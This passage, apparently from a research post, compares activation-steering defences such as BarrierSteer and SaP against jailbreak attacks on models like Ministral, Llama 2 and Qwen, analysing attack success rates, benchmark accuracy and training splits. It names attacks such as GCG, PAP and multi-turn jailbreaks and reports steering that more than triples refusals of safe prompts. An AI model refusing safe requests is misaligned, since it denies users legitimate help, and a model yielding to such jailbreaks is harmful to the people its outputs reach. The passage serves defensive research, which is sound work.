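Raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.2 on Ministral lowered the success of adaptive attacks from 20% to 11%. It also more than tripled refusals of safe prompts and cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 63% to 10%. The method works on this model only within a narrow range of strengths, and a developer would have to find that range separately for each new model.

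With BarrierSteer, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 24.94% to 12.95% even at a strength of 0.01. It fell about as far with the other methods, to 12.43% with activation addition, 13.12% with directional ablation and 12.63% with SaP. Four such different methods would be unlikely to reduce arithmetic accuracy by about the same amount while leaving MMLU within a point or so of its original score. I suspect that something common to all the steered runs lowered the GSM8K score, such as the code that edits activations during generation. Running that code with a correction of zero would show whether it caused the drop.

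### Why did SaP do so badly in the rerun?

Chen and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of 3.25% for SaP on Ministral, but Tran and colleagues measured 23.91%. The two averages cover slightly different attacks. On the eight attacks that both papers used, the gap is wider, at 1.7% against 25.3%.

| | SaP's own experiments | Rerun for BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks used in training | the three most successful on each model | all nine |
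| Split between training and testing | by attack prompt | by harmful request |
| Steering weight on violated facets | 0.25 for Ministral, 4 for Llama 2, 10 for Qwen2 | 2 for every model |
| Ninth attack in the average | an adaptive attack | PAP, which uses persuasion |

The data split is probably the most important difference. When researchers divide it by attack prompt, the same harmful request can appear in training with one adversarial wording and in testing with another. The facets can then learn to recognize the request. In the rerun, all the test requests were new, which is closer to what a deployed defence would face.

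But the split is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the rerun, SaP had no effect on Llama 2. GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string of tokens to the request, succeeded 22.5% of the time with and without SaP, whereas in SaP's original experiments the rate fell from 30% to 0.4%. Few attacks on Llama 2 succeed, so only 3.6% of the activations in the rerun's training data were unsafe. The original experiments used the three most successful attacks for training, which should give the facets a larger share of unsafe examples. BarrierSteer was trained on the same imbalanced data as SaP in the rerun, but its loss has an adjustable weight on unsafe examples that SaP's lacks.

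The steering weights also differed. For Qwen, SaP used a weight of 5,000 on a term that rewards moving deep inside the polytope, and the rerun used 0.0001. The rerun checked one of the weights on Gemma, where changing it from 1 to 20 left the success rate between 8.0% and 8.5%. It reports no such check on Ministral or Llama.

The rerun is good evidence that SaP's published numbers overstate how well it handles new requests. It is weaker evidence that flat facets are the reason, because nobody retuned SaP for the new split. Running both methods on both splits would test the two claims separately.

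### Better classifiers that steered worse

A result in the SaP paper seems to contradict BarrierSteer's success. Chen and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks, with about as many parameters as SaP, to classify the same activations, then used them to steer by the same gradient procedure. On all three models, the networks classified better than SaP but steered worse. The last column below averages the results for each attack.

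| Model | Accuracy, SaP | Accuracy, network | ASR unsteered | ASR, SaP | ASR, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 91.24% | 97.28% | 12.9% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 90.82% | 92.90% | 55.8% | 3.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 83.96% | 87.56% | 27.6% | 11.8% | 16.4% |

On Ministral, steering with the network even raised the success rate of one attack, AutoPrompt, from 48% to 74%. Adding five more layers to the network made little difference on Llama and Ministral and raised the attack success rate on Qwen.

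The paper concludes that steering needs a better geometric model of the activations, not just an accurate classifier. An accurate classifier does seem to be insufficient, but this isn't a comparison of flat and curved boundaries, because SaP's boundaries can bend too. The difference is in the training loss. SaP and BarrierSteer penalize each violated facet or barrier in proportion to the size of the violation, while the networks that steered badly were trained with cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression.

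That difference matters when the steering follows a gradient. A classifier trained with cross-entropy usually ends in a sigmoid or a similar function, which is almost flat where the classifier is confident, so following the gradient of its probability would steer less as confidence rises. At a score of 10, the slope of the sigmoid is about 0.000045. If the raw score changes by 1 for each unit the activation moves, a hundred steps of size 0.01 would move the activation by 1 unit using the raw score's gradient, but by about 0.000045 using the probability's. The penalty on a SaP facet has the same slope however large the violation is, until the activation crosses the boundary.

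BarrierSteer also avoids the problem, because its formula divides by the squared length of the gradient. Multiplying a barrier by 10, or by a thousandth, therefore leaves the correction unchanged. In SaP's procedure, by contrast, the weights have to suit the scale of the scores. SaP tunes them for each model, and weights that suit its scores may be wrong for a network's scores.

This explanation fits both papers, but neither tests it. It depends on whether SaP steered with the network's probability or its raw score, which the paper doesn't specify. It also can't be complete, because the networks cut the adaptive attack's success on Llama from 60% to zero, so they didn't always steer too weakly. An easy test would be to train a network with cross-entropy, then steer with its raw score and BarrierSteer's formula. If attack success fell to BarrierSteer's level, the steering rule would be the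 cause; otherwise it would be the loss or the data.

### Other ways to steer with curves

*ODESteer* (Zhao et al., 2026) addresses the weakness of a single large step by taking several smaller ones and adapting the direction as the activation moves. Its barrier is the logarithm of the ratio of the density of desirable activations to the density of undesirable ones at a given point. The barrier is linear if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, and its gradient is then the covariance-corrected difference of means. It curves when the groups' distributions have different shapes. The reported gains over earlier steering methods are modest, at 5.7% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 2.4% on a test of toxic text.

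Other researchers apply barriers to something other than a single activation. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* treats the whole conversation as the state that changes over time. A neural barrier predicts where the conversation is heading and filters out queries that would make it unsafe, which suits attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns. When risk has built up in an answer, *RBCBF* goes back to an earlier point and then corrects the probabilities of the next tokens. An earlier method by Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) derived its barrier from an existing large safety classifier, which Tran and colleagues consider too slow for practical use.

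Other methods curve the path along which an activation moves, rather than the boundary. They rotate the activation instead of adding a vector to it, which changes its direction but keeps its length. BarrierSteer still adds vectors, which can change an activation's length, and this change might be one reason strong steering damages a model. BarrierSteer suggests combining its barriers with rotations, but the barriers in such a combination could just as easily be flat.
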